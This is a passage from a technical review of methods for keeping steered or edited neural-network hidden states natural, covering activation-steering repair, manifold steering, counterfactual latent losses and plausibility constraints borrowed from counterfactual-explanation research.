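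Language models mostly judged how strongly the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. In all three tests, the repair made the concept stronger at the same level of fluency. The "evil" vector, for example, reached a strength of 3 with the repair and only 2 without it before fluency fell to 34 out of 100. In the sentiment test, the corresponding strengths were 1.6 and 1.2 times the average length of a hidden state. When the larger Llama continued a sentence about government plans, it produced a number with an endless string of zeros under steering alone, but described a 1,000-kilometre railway line with the repair.

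A comparison at equal fluency shows that the repair does more than weaken the edit, which is good evidence that unnatural states caused part of the lost fluency. The repair might also help in two simpler ways. It returns an overlong state to an ordinary length, and it adds fresh noise at every token, which could break up the repetition common in heavily steered text. Noise alone wouldn't explain why GLPs trained with more computing power gave better results on the smaller Llama. A comparison with states that had only been shortened would test the effect of length.

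The benefit also came mainly at extreme strengths, where the added vector was at least as long as the average hidden state. The side effects that Ong and colleagues found in Gemma-3-12B came from far shorter vectors, so there is much less for the repair to fix. Improving GLPs also takes far more computation. Halving the gap between the training loss and its lowest possible value takes about 60 times as much, according to the GLP researchers' fitted curve.

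None of these tests measured selectivity, and measuring fluency can't substitute for it. In one example, the researchers asked the larger Llama to solve a cubic equation while steering it towards proper nouns and dates. Without the repair, the model produced a long list of lettered answer options, while with the repair it wrote a more readable but invented history of the equation, with dates. The repaired text fits the concept better, but the model still didn't solve the equation. An audit of many behaviours, like the one in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, could show whether the repair reduces side effects or only makes the affected text more readable.

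A repaired state may also be natural in general but wrong for its context, because the GLP has no information about the rest of the sentence. There is still almost surely no prompt that would produce exactly the repaired state, because the counting argument behind Mishra and colleagues' proof applies to any state with random noise in it.

### Following a curve through natural states

Some concepts have values in a known order, which allows a simpler model of natural states. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) studied questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" in Llama 3.1 8B. The hidden states for the seven answers form a loop in calendar order. A straight line between two days on opposite sides crosses the middle of the loop, where natural states are rare.

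To avoid the middle, they reduced the states to 64 principal components, averaged them over all questions with the same answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Manifold steering moves a state along this curve, so a state going from Tuesday to Friday passes Wednesday and Thursday. Linear steering moves it in a straight line. They did the same for months, letters and ages, replacing the hidden state with each of 50 points along each path and averaging the outputs over 16 prompts.

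They judged each path by its naturalness energy, which measures how far the outputs lie from those of the unedited model. They first fitted a second curve, this time through the model's natural output probabilities for the possible answers plus an "other" category. The energy is then

$$E=\int_0^1 \min_{q}\Big(-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i(t)\,q_i}\Big)\,dt$$

where p(t) is the output at position t along the steered path and q is any distribution on the natural curve. Suppose a steered model gives Monday and Thursday a probability of 0.5 each, and the nearest natural distribution gives Monday 0.9 and its two neighbours 0.05 each. The sum is √0.45, or 0.67, and this point contributes a distance of 0.40. Identical distributions have a distance of zero.

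| Concept | Energy, linear steering | Energy, manifold steering |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Manifold steering reduced the energy by a factor of 2.8 on average. The ratios are easier to interpret than the energies themselves. If 5.21 were literally the average energy over the path, steered and natural distributions would overlap by only about 0.5%, which doesn't fit the smooth progression through the ages that Wurgaft and colleagues show.

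On the straight path, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes received more probability than any single day. Shifting probability to unrelated words is damage by any standard, but whether skipping days is damage depends on what the user wants. Someone who needs the answer "Friday" doesn't need the edit to pass through Wednesday. Both paths start and end at the same two averages, so the curved one helps only with partial edits.

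Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They searched for hidden states that would make the outputs follow the natural curve, then measured how closely those states followed the curve of natural states. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the scores were 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. In these tasks, natural outputs tended to require fairly natural states. But the search covered only the 32 leading components of natural states, so it couldn't have found less natural states outside those components that gave the same outputs.

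The energy covers only the answers to one question, so it can't detect a change in an unrelated concept. The trial closest to a selectivity test uses a 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words. The prompt is a random walk over the grid, from which the model learns which words are neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a surface to the resulting states and found that they could change the column without changing the row, and vice versa. This is encouraging, but the case is easy because every row occurs with every column, so changing one alone produces a combination that already occurs in the grid. The result therefore doesn't show what happens when a selective edit has to break a strong correlation.

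Another test used a small network that predicts video frames of a car climbing a hill. Moving its hidden state in a straight line between two positions blurred the car, while moving it along the fitted curve took the car smoothly up the slope. The frames are better evidence than the correlations, because Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the "output" probabilities for position from distances between hidden states, which guaranteed some agreement between the two.

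All these concepts are simple and ordered, and in the language tasks the answer is the concept itself. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested concepts such as refusal or sycophancy, which have no obvious sequence of values to draw a curve through.

### Learning the geometry without labels

Manifold steering requires someone to sort the hidden states by answer and specify the order of the answers. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, May 2026) removed both requirements. Its method still needs a list of the possible answers, such as the seven days of the week, but no labels for individual prompts.

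They train an encoder φ that compresses a state of 4,096 numbers into one number per possible answer. Its training target is that two states should be far apart after compression if the model gives very different answer probabilities for them, and close together if the probabilities are similar. They then look for the path between two states that is shortest by this measure. If J is the matrix of φ's derivatives at the current state, a small step Δ has length

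$$\sqrt{\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2+\epsilon\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}$$

where ε is a small positive number. A step that changes the predicted answers is long, while one that leaves them unchanged costs almost nothing.

Oozeer and colleagues compared their method with the two earlier ones on the same four concepts, using the instruction-tuned version of the model. The last two columns show the probability of the intended answer at the end of the path, where the linear and curve methods have identical values.

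| Concept | Energy, linear | Energy, labelled curve | Energy, label-free | Probability, linear and curve | Probability, label-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

In the new experiment, the labelled curve's results hardly differ from the straight line's, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues found a nearly threefold advantage for the curve. The two set-ups must differ somehow, because neither of these older methods steered well this time. On the weekday task, the model's top prediction was a day of the week at only 4 to 5% of the points along the two methods' paths.

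The label-free method was much more natural on weekdays and months, but less natural on letters and ages. Oozeer and colleagues attribute its worse results on letters and ages to the other methods' failure to steer, which keeps their outputs close to where they started. Naturalness energy does have this weakness, since an edit that does nothing has an energy near zero, just as it has perfect selectivity. The score therefore means little without a measure of how far the target changed. The explanation fits ages, where the label-free method made the intended answer far more probable, but not letters, where all three methods ended at about the same low probability and the label-free path was still the least natural.

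Oozeer and colleagues point out a more serious problem with their own comparison. Their method replaces all 4,096 numbers at the edited position, while the older methods replace only the 64-dimensional part and keep the rest of the prompt's own state. When they trained versions of their encoder on the 64-dimensional states, none of the 22 they tried did better than a straight line. Replacing the whole state may therefore explain more of the improvement than the learned geometry.

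Oozeer and colleagues checked the geometry for weekdays by calculating the distance measure exactly from the model's last few layers instead of using the encoder. The resulting paths differed from the encoder's by only 0.2% of the distance between their endpoints. The two sets would also agree this closely if both were nearly straight, so the most useful missing comparison is with a straight line through all 4,096 dimensions, which they list among their next steps.

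Full replacement is also a poor starting point for selective edits, because it discards everything else the state held about the prompt. Copying in another patient's hidden state, for example, would discard the first patient's other findings. Later layers can still use the states of other words, but neither the energy nor the answer probability measures what information those layers lose. Like manifold steering, the method has been tested only on simple ordered concepts.

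### Training edits to aim at natural counterparts

Grant and colleagues use natural states earlier in the process, when an editing method is learning which directions to copy. For each planned edit, they find inputs that already have the concept values the edited state should have, and average the hidden states that those inputs produce. The average is the counterfactual latent, h_CL. The Counterfactual Latent loss penalises an edited state ĥ for being far from it or pointing in a different direction:

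$$L_{CL}=\tfrac12\lVert \hat h-h_{CL}\rVert^2-\tfrac12\cos(\hat h,h_{CL})$$

They multiply this loss by a weight and add it to the usual answer-based loss for Distributed Alignment Search (DAS). For an edit meant to give edema without effusion, the target is the average state of patients with exactly that combination. Unlike the GLP, this loss doesn't pull effusion back towards its usual correlation with edema, because the user specifies the full combination.

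Grant and colleagues first tried the loss on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model they had used to measure divergence. When the loss had a small weight, the edited states moved closer to natural ones by Earth Mover's Distance, and the share of edits that produced the expected answer stayed the same or rose slightly. Much of the original departure from natural states was therefore unnecessary for the edits to succeed, but this doesn't show that the departure was harmful.

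To test generalisation, they used their synthetic data, in which each of ten classes combines a feature that has two possible values with one that has five. They replaced the answer-based loss with the new loss, applied only to the dimensions that DAS had identified as carrying a feature. The distance from natural states fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy rose from 99.7% to 99.9%. Each class has its own pair of values, so an edit that disturbed the other feature would usually give the wrong class. The 99.7% accuracy before the new loss therefore means that selectivity between the two features was already almost perfect, which left little to improve.

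The difference was clearer when Grant and colleagues trained DAS on one group of classes and tested it on another with different spacing. In this test, edits were more accurate when DAS learned its directions with the Counterfactual Latent loss than when it learned them from answers alone. This may be because the edited states were more natural, but the new loss also gives DAS much more information, since a whole target vector constrains the directions more than a class label does. Grant and colleagues describe the synthetic settings as narrow and simple, and note that the loss reduces harmless departures from natural states as well as harmful ones.

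Averaging can also produce a poor target, as it would for the ring of natural states described earlier and for class A in Grant and colleagues' hand-built network.

The method depends mainly on finding natural states with the desired combination. Grant and colleagues generated suitable inputs for the 7-billion-parameter model, which is practical for short text prompts with known rules. A hospital would need X-rays from real patients with the right findings. When findings are strongly correlated, the combinations that a selective edit produces have the fewest examples.

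## Plausibility constraints from counterfactual explanation research

Suppose a bank's program refuses someone a loan. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the application that would have reversed the decision, such as a savings balance of 600 instead of 200. The nearest application with the desired outcome can be impossible, so researchers have developed several constraints to rule out such cases. Concept edits minimise a very similar objective, so the same constraints might make edited hidden states more natural.

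### An objective with no plausibility term

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, find the counterfactual x′ for an input x by solving

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here f is the model's score, y′ is the desired score and d is a distance. In practice, they solve for x′ with λ fixed, then raise λ and repeat until the score is close enough to y′.

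The first term measures validity, or whether the change produces the required result. *TABCF* (2024), on counterfactuals for tabular data, treats validity as the most essential property. The second term measures proximity, or closeness to the original. No term measures plausibility, the degree to which x′ could pass for a real example.

Laguna and colleagues point out that their editing method makes the same trade-off. The probe loss measures validity and the distance from the original hidden state measures proximity, again with no term for plausibility. But they keep λ fixed, so an edit can stop before the probe's output matches the target. They also target concept values, not the decision itself, which the later layers then compute.

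Wachter and colleagues' examples show why a missing plausibility term matters. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, an entrance exam score and an earlier grade average, then looked for input values that would give each student an average prediction. Race is 0 or 1 in the data, but the nearest solutions by Euclidean distance included values of 0.9 and −1.0. When the researchers allowed only 0 and 1, one solution required a grade average of −1.6 and another 8.4.

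Dividing each variable's change by its typical variation brought the grade averages back into a normal range, but this rescaling still ignores correlations. In the earlier example, where edema and effusion have a correlation of 0.9, raising both by realistic amounts counts as a change 1.9 times as large as raising edema alone. Choosing the smaller change therefore means choosing the edit that breaks the correlation.

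Wachter and colleagues considered it at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a "possible world" as for it to be close to the original. They also warned that counterfactuals for images weren't yet reliable, because a tiny change can move an image slightly outside the range of real ones and change its label. The warning probably applies to hidden states too, since they also have many dimensions.

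Wachter and colleagues chose not to model causal relations between variables. One purpose of a counterfactual is to help people find mistakes in their records, and the researchers thought it sensible to treat mistakes in different entries as independent. A mistyped exam score, for example, is no evidence that the grade average is wrong. This argument is weaker for a network's concept readings, because their errors on the same image can be correlated.

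### Ways to keep counterfactuals plausible

In *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019) aim to find the input nearest to the original that gets the desired decision, among inputs whose probability density exceeds a threshold γ. Their method, REVISE, approximates this with a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder compresses an input into a short code and a decoder rebuilds an input from the code. REVISE encodes the original input and changes the code in small steps until the decoded input gets the desired decision, while penalising distance from the original. Every candidate comes from the decoder, so it should resemble the training data.

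Joshi and colleagues tested REVISE on credit-card clients whom a classifier expected to default. For one client, an earlier method recommended raising the latest payment from 80 to 6,010 and changing the recorded marital status. REVISE avoided the large payment increase but changed seven attributes instead of two. When the classifier was a neural network, REVISE also produced a profile in which the latest bill, 2,060, was higher than the largest bill of the last six months, 1,549. Joshi and colleagues suggest searching over the inputs directly, with explicit rules, and using the generative model only as a penalty.

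Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, also search a VAE's codes. Their method, C-CHVAE, looks for the smallest change to the code, so it needs no distance measure for the inputs. It also conditions the VAE on attributes that must stay fixed, such as age, so a suggestion for a 22-year-old should be typical of applicants that age.

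Pawelczyk and colleagues check that a counterfactual is not an outlier among its neighbours and that it is connected to correctly classified examples. They measure the difficulty of reaching it by how many percentiles the attributes must move. In their illustration, a 22-year-old applicant without a degree can reduce card debt from 5,000 to 3,500 and raise savings from 200 to 600, a total shift of 40 percentiles. The alternative is to quadruple a monthly income of 2,500 and close three of five loans, a shift of 75 percentiles that makes the applicant an outlier. In their experiments, however, more plausible counterfactuals tended to be harder to achieve.

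*FACE* (Poyiadzi and colleagues, 2019) uses real examples instead of generated ones. The method works in four steps:

1. Connect each training example to its near neighbours.
2. Give a connection a higher cost if it crosses a region with little data. As *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) explains, implementations often estimate the density only at the connection's midpoint.
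3. Remove connections that lead to results the user has ruled out.
4. Find the cheapest path from the applicant to an example with the desired decision.

The result is a real case, so it can't contain a contradiction like the one in the credit-card bills. But the standard implementation's memory use grows with the square of the number of examples, so *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) used only a fraction of its data. A full table of pairs for the hidden states of all 54,276 chest X-rays in Laguna and colleagues' experiments would take about 12 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

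That is feasible, but the method suits loan applicants better than hidden states. An applicant has to pass through the intermediate stages, whereas an edit can go directly to the endpoint. The endpoint would also be another patient's hidden state, which encodes that patient's other findings.

A simpler approach adds a penalty that grows as a candidate moves into a sparse region of the data or away from its nearest training examples. The penalty doesn't rule out any input, and its weight determines how much plausibility matters.

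A counterfactual can be plausible but impossible for the person concerned. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) gives the example of telling someone to change race to get a job. Its method adds fixed constraints from domain experts to a modified VAE, along with softer ones inferred from the data through causal analysis. In a concept edit, a fixed constraint could prevent changes to findings that a doctor has already confirmed.

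### Conceptual counterfactual explanations

*Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2021) applies counterfactual search to concept directions in a hidden layer. The method starts with a misclassified image and searches for the concept changes that would correct the label. For example, if a network mistakes a zebra for an African hunting dog, the explanation might be that the stripes are too faint.

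They assembled 170 concepts, usually with 100 images that showed each one and 100 that didn't. For each concept, they trained a linear classifier on the network's next-to-last layer, and kept the 168 that were accurate enough on other images. Let cᵢ be the classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and let dᵢ be the highest score the concept reached in its training images. The method then solves

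$$\min_{w}\;L\Big(y,\;t\big(z+\textstyle\sum_i w_i\,d_i\,c_i\big)\Big)+\alpha\lVert w\rVert_1+\beta\lVert w\rVert_2,\qquad w^{\min}\le w\le w^{\max}$$

where z is the hidden state, t stands for the remaining layers and y is the correct label. A weight wᵢ of 1 adds the largest amount of concept i seen in its training images. The α and β terms keep the weights small and most of them at zero, so the explanation involves few concepts.

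The limits on w are a simple plausibility constraint, although Abid and colleagues call them "validity" constraints. If the classifier already detects a concept, the edit can't add more of it. Otherwise, the edit can raise the concept's score to dᵢ at most. For example, if dᵢ is 4 and the current score is −1, a w of 1.25 brings the score to 4, so w can't exceed 1.25. Similar limits apply to removing a concept.

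These limits prevent extreme edits, whereas Grant and colleagues mention patching experiments that multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. But each limit applies to only one concept. Suppose two concepts both have a current score of −1 and a maximum of 4, and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Adding the allowed 5 to both concepts raises each score to 7, because each edit also adds 3 to the other concept's score.

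The limits also allow unusual combinations. An edit that adds severe edema without effusion passes if each value is normal by itself, even if the two values rarely occur together. Because the edits follow classifier weights, they also tend to push states in directions where natural states vary little.

To test the explanations, Abid and colleagues trained 20 networks to recognise five kinds of animal, each with one planted bias. In one case, every training photograph of a dog contained snow. They then gave each network 50 misclassified images without the planted feature. The method listed that feature among its top three explanations 95% of the time, compared with 4% for a network without the bias and 2% for random guesses.

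A simpler version, which tried each concept separately and had no limits, reached 91%. This test could hardly show the benefit of the limits, because the planted feature was always absent from the image and the limits did not prevent the method from adding it. In a separate demonstration, the training photographs of dogs contained either water or a bed. For a misclassified photograph that already contained water, the simpler version still suggested adding water, while the limits reduced the score for water.

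Abid and colleagues also tested medical image classifiers. One skin classifier was trained on 259 images of allergic contact dermatitis on the lightest skin but only 24 on dark skin. It misclassified 24 test images of this condition on dark skin, and for 23 of them, "dark skin type" was among the three concepts whose removal would help most. Another classifier was trained only on frontal chest X-rays. For all 150 side views it misclassified, "lateral view" was the concept whose removal would help most.

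These results are good evidence that concept edits can identify the causes of mistakes, but they don't show that the edited states were natural. The side-view case is unusual because the network had never trained on side-view images, so removing "lateral view" could have moved the original states closer to natural ones.

### Adding a density term to concept edits

A density penalty can be added to Laguna and colleagues' objective directly:

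$$z'=\arg\min_{\tilde z}\;\lambda\,L_c\big(q(\tilde z),c'\big)+d(z,\tilde z)+\mu\,\big(-\log p(\tilde z)\big)$$

Here p is an estimate of the density of natural states, and μ is the weight on plausibility. Setting μ to 0 gives the original method.

The edema and effusion example shows the effect of μ. Suppose the edit starts from the average state, raises edema by exactly 2 and sets no target for effusion. With squared Euclidean distance and a Gaussian density, effusion then rises by 1.8μ/(μ + 0.38).

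| μ | Change in effusion | Mahalanobis length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 4.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 3.83 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 2.30 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 2.01 |

As μ grows, the edit shifts from the probe's weight vector, w, towards Σw, the shortest edit in Mahalanobis distance. This makes the edited state more natural but also adds more unsupported effusion.

The concept list usually also includes a target that keeps effusion at its current reading, so the concept and density terms conflict. With squared losses and λ = 4, the edit raises edema by 1.6 and leaves effusion unchanged when μ is 0. At μ = 1, it raises edema by 1.16 and effusion by 0.36. A larger λ would bring both readings closer to their targets but make the state less natural.

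The density term also affects properties that nobody is editing. If a patient's state is 3 standard deviations from the average in some independent direction with variance 1, setting μ to 1 moves it back to 2, even when no concept is being corrected. This could erase an unusual but accurate finding.

A penalty that applies only below a density threshold, like Joshi and colleagues' γ, would leave ordinary states alone, but it could be too lenient. Suppose states have 4,096 dimensions and a Gaussian distribution, and the threshold excludes the 5% of natural states with the lowest density. An edit to a typical state could then reach a Mahalanobis length of about 12 before the penalty applied. The edema edit, at 4.59, is well below that length and would not be penalized.

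### Estimating density in a hidden layer

The simplest choice for p is a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of natural states. A VAE can fit more complicated distributions and gives a lower bound on log p. The search needs only the gradient of log p, so a denoiser such as the activation diffusion model described earlier could supply it without calculating p.

Hidden states have some advantages here. Researchers can collect them by running the network on unlabelled images, whereas probes need concept labels. Hidden states also contain only continuous numbers. Tables of personal data mix numbers with categories, and *TABCF* identifies this mix as an obstacle for most generative models.

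An optimiser can exploit errors in the density model, just as it can exploit a probe's errors, by finding states to which the model wrongly assigns a high density. Researchers should therefore check the edited states with a second density model that was not used in the search.

### Where the transfer breaks down

People can recognise many implausible inputs. For example, named columns make it clear that a largest bill of 1,549 contradicts a latest bill of 2,060. If a VAE produced a hidden state with a similar contradiction, nobody would notice it by reading thousands of unnamed numbers. Before relying on a density model, researchers could test whether it detects known faults, such as states that combine coordinates from two different patients.

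High density also doesn't show that an edit changed the right concepts. Another patient's hidden state, for example, is natural but encodes that patient's findings. Searching a VAE's codes adds another risk, because the decoder only approximately reproduces the original state even when the code is unchanged.

Rare but true combinations are harder to handle. If a hidden state fully determines its concepts, c, then

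$$-\log p(z)=-\log p(z\mid c)-\log p(c)$$

The first part measures how unusual the state is for its combination of concepts, and the second measures how rare the combination is. If 20% of patients have both edema and effusion and 1% have edema alone, the second part is 3.0 higher for edema alone. The penalty would therefore push a correct diagnosis towards a more common one.

Using only −log p(z | c′) would avoid this. This is similar to C-CHVAE's use of fixed attributes, but the density model would condition on every concept value the editor wants. However, estimating p(z | c′) requires examples of the rare combination, or a model that can generalise to it from common ones.

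### Constraints already tried on hidden states

Researchers have tried several of these ideas on hidden states, though usually not in the form that counterfactual explanations use.

| Constraint | Trials so far |
|---|---|
| Limits on each concept's movement | Abid and colleagues, in image classifiers |
| Training edits to resemble natural counterparts | Grant and colleagues, in a language model and on synthetic data |
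| Projection onto mixtures of natural states | Grant and colleagues, in a hand-built network |
| Repair with a generative model after steering | In two Llama models |
| Paths that follow natural states | In language models, for simple ordered concepts |
| Causal rules | On predicted concepts in bottleneck models, but not on ordinary hidden states |

The extended objective with μ appears to be untested on hidden layers, as do searches through a VAE's codes and through FACE's graph of stored examples.

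Projection would be hard to apply to a large network. Grant and colleagues define the allowed region as all weighted averages of a class's natural states. With 2,000 examples of 4,096 numbers each, that region spans at most 1,999 dimensions. A new natural state would almost certainly lie outside it, so projection would alter even an unedited state.

Researchers could easily test the extended objective on Laguna and colleagues' X-ray networks by running the same corrections at several values of μ, adjusting λ each time so that the target readings changed equally. If a larger μ improved the labels without disturbing findings that were already correct, unnatural states were probably part of the problem. Patients with rare combinations of findings would need a separate analysis, because improvements in common cases could hide new errors in theirs.
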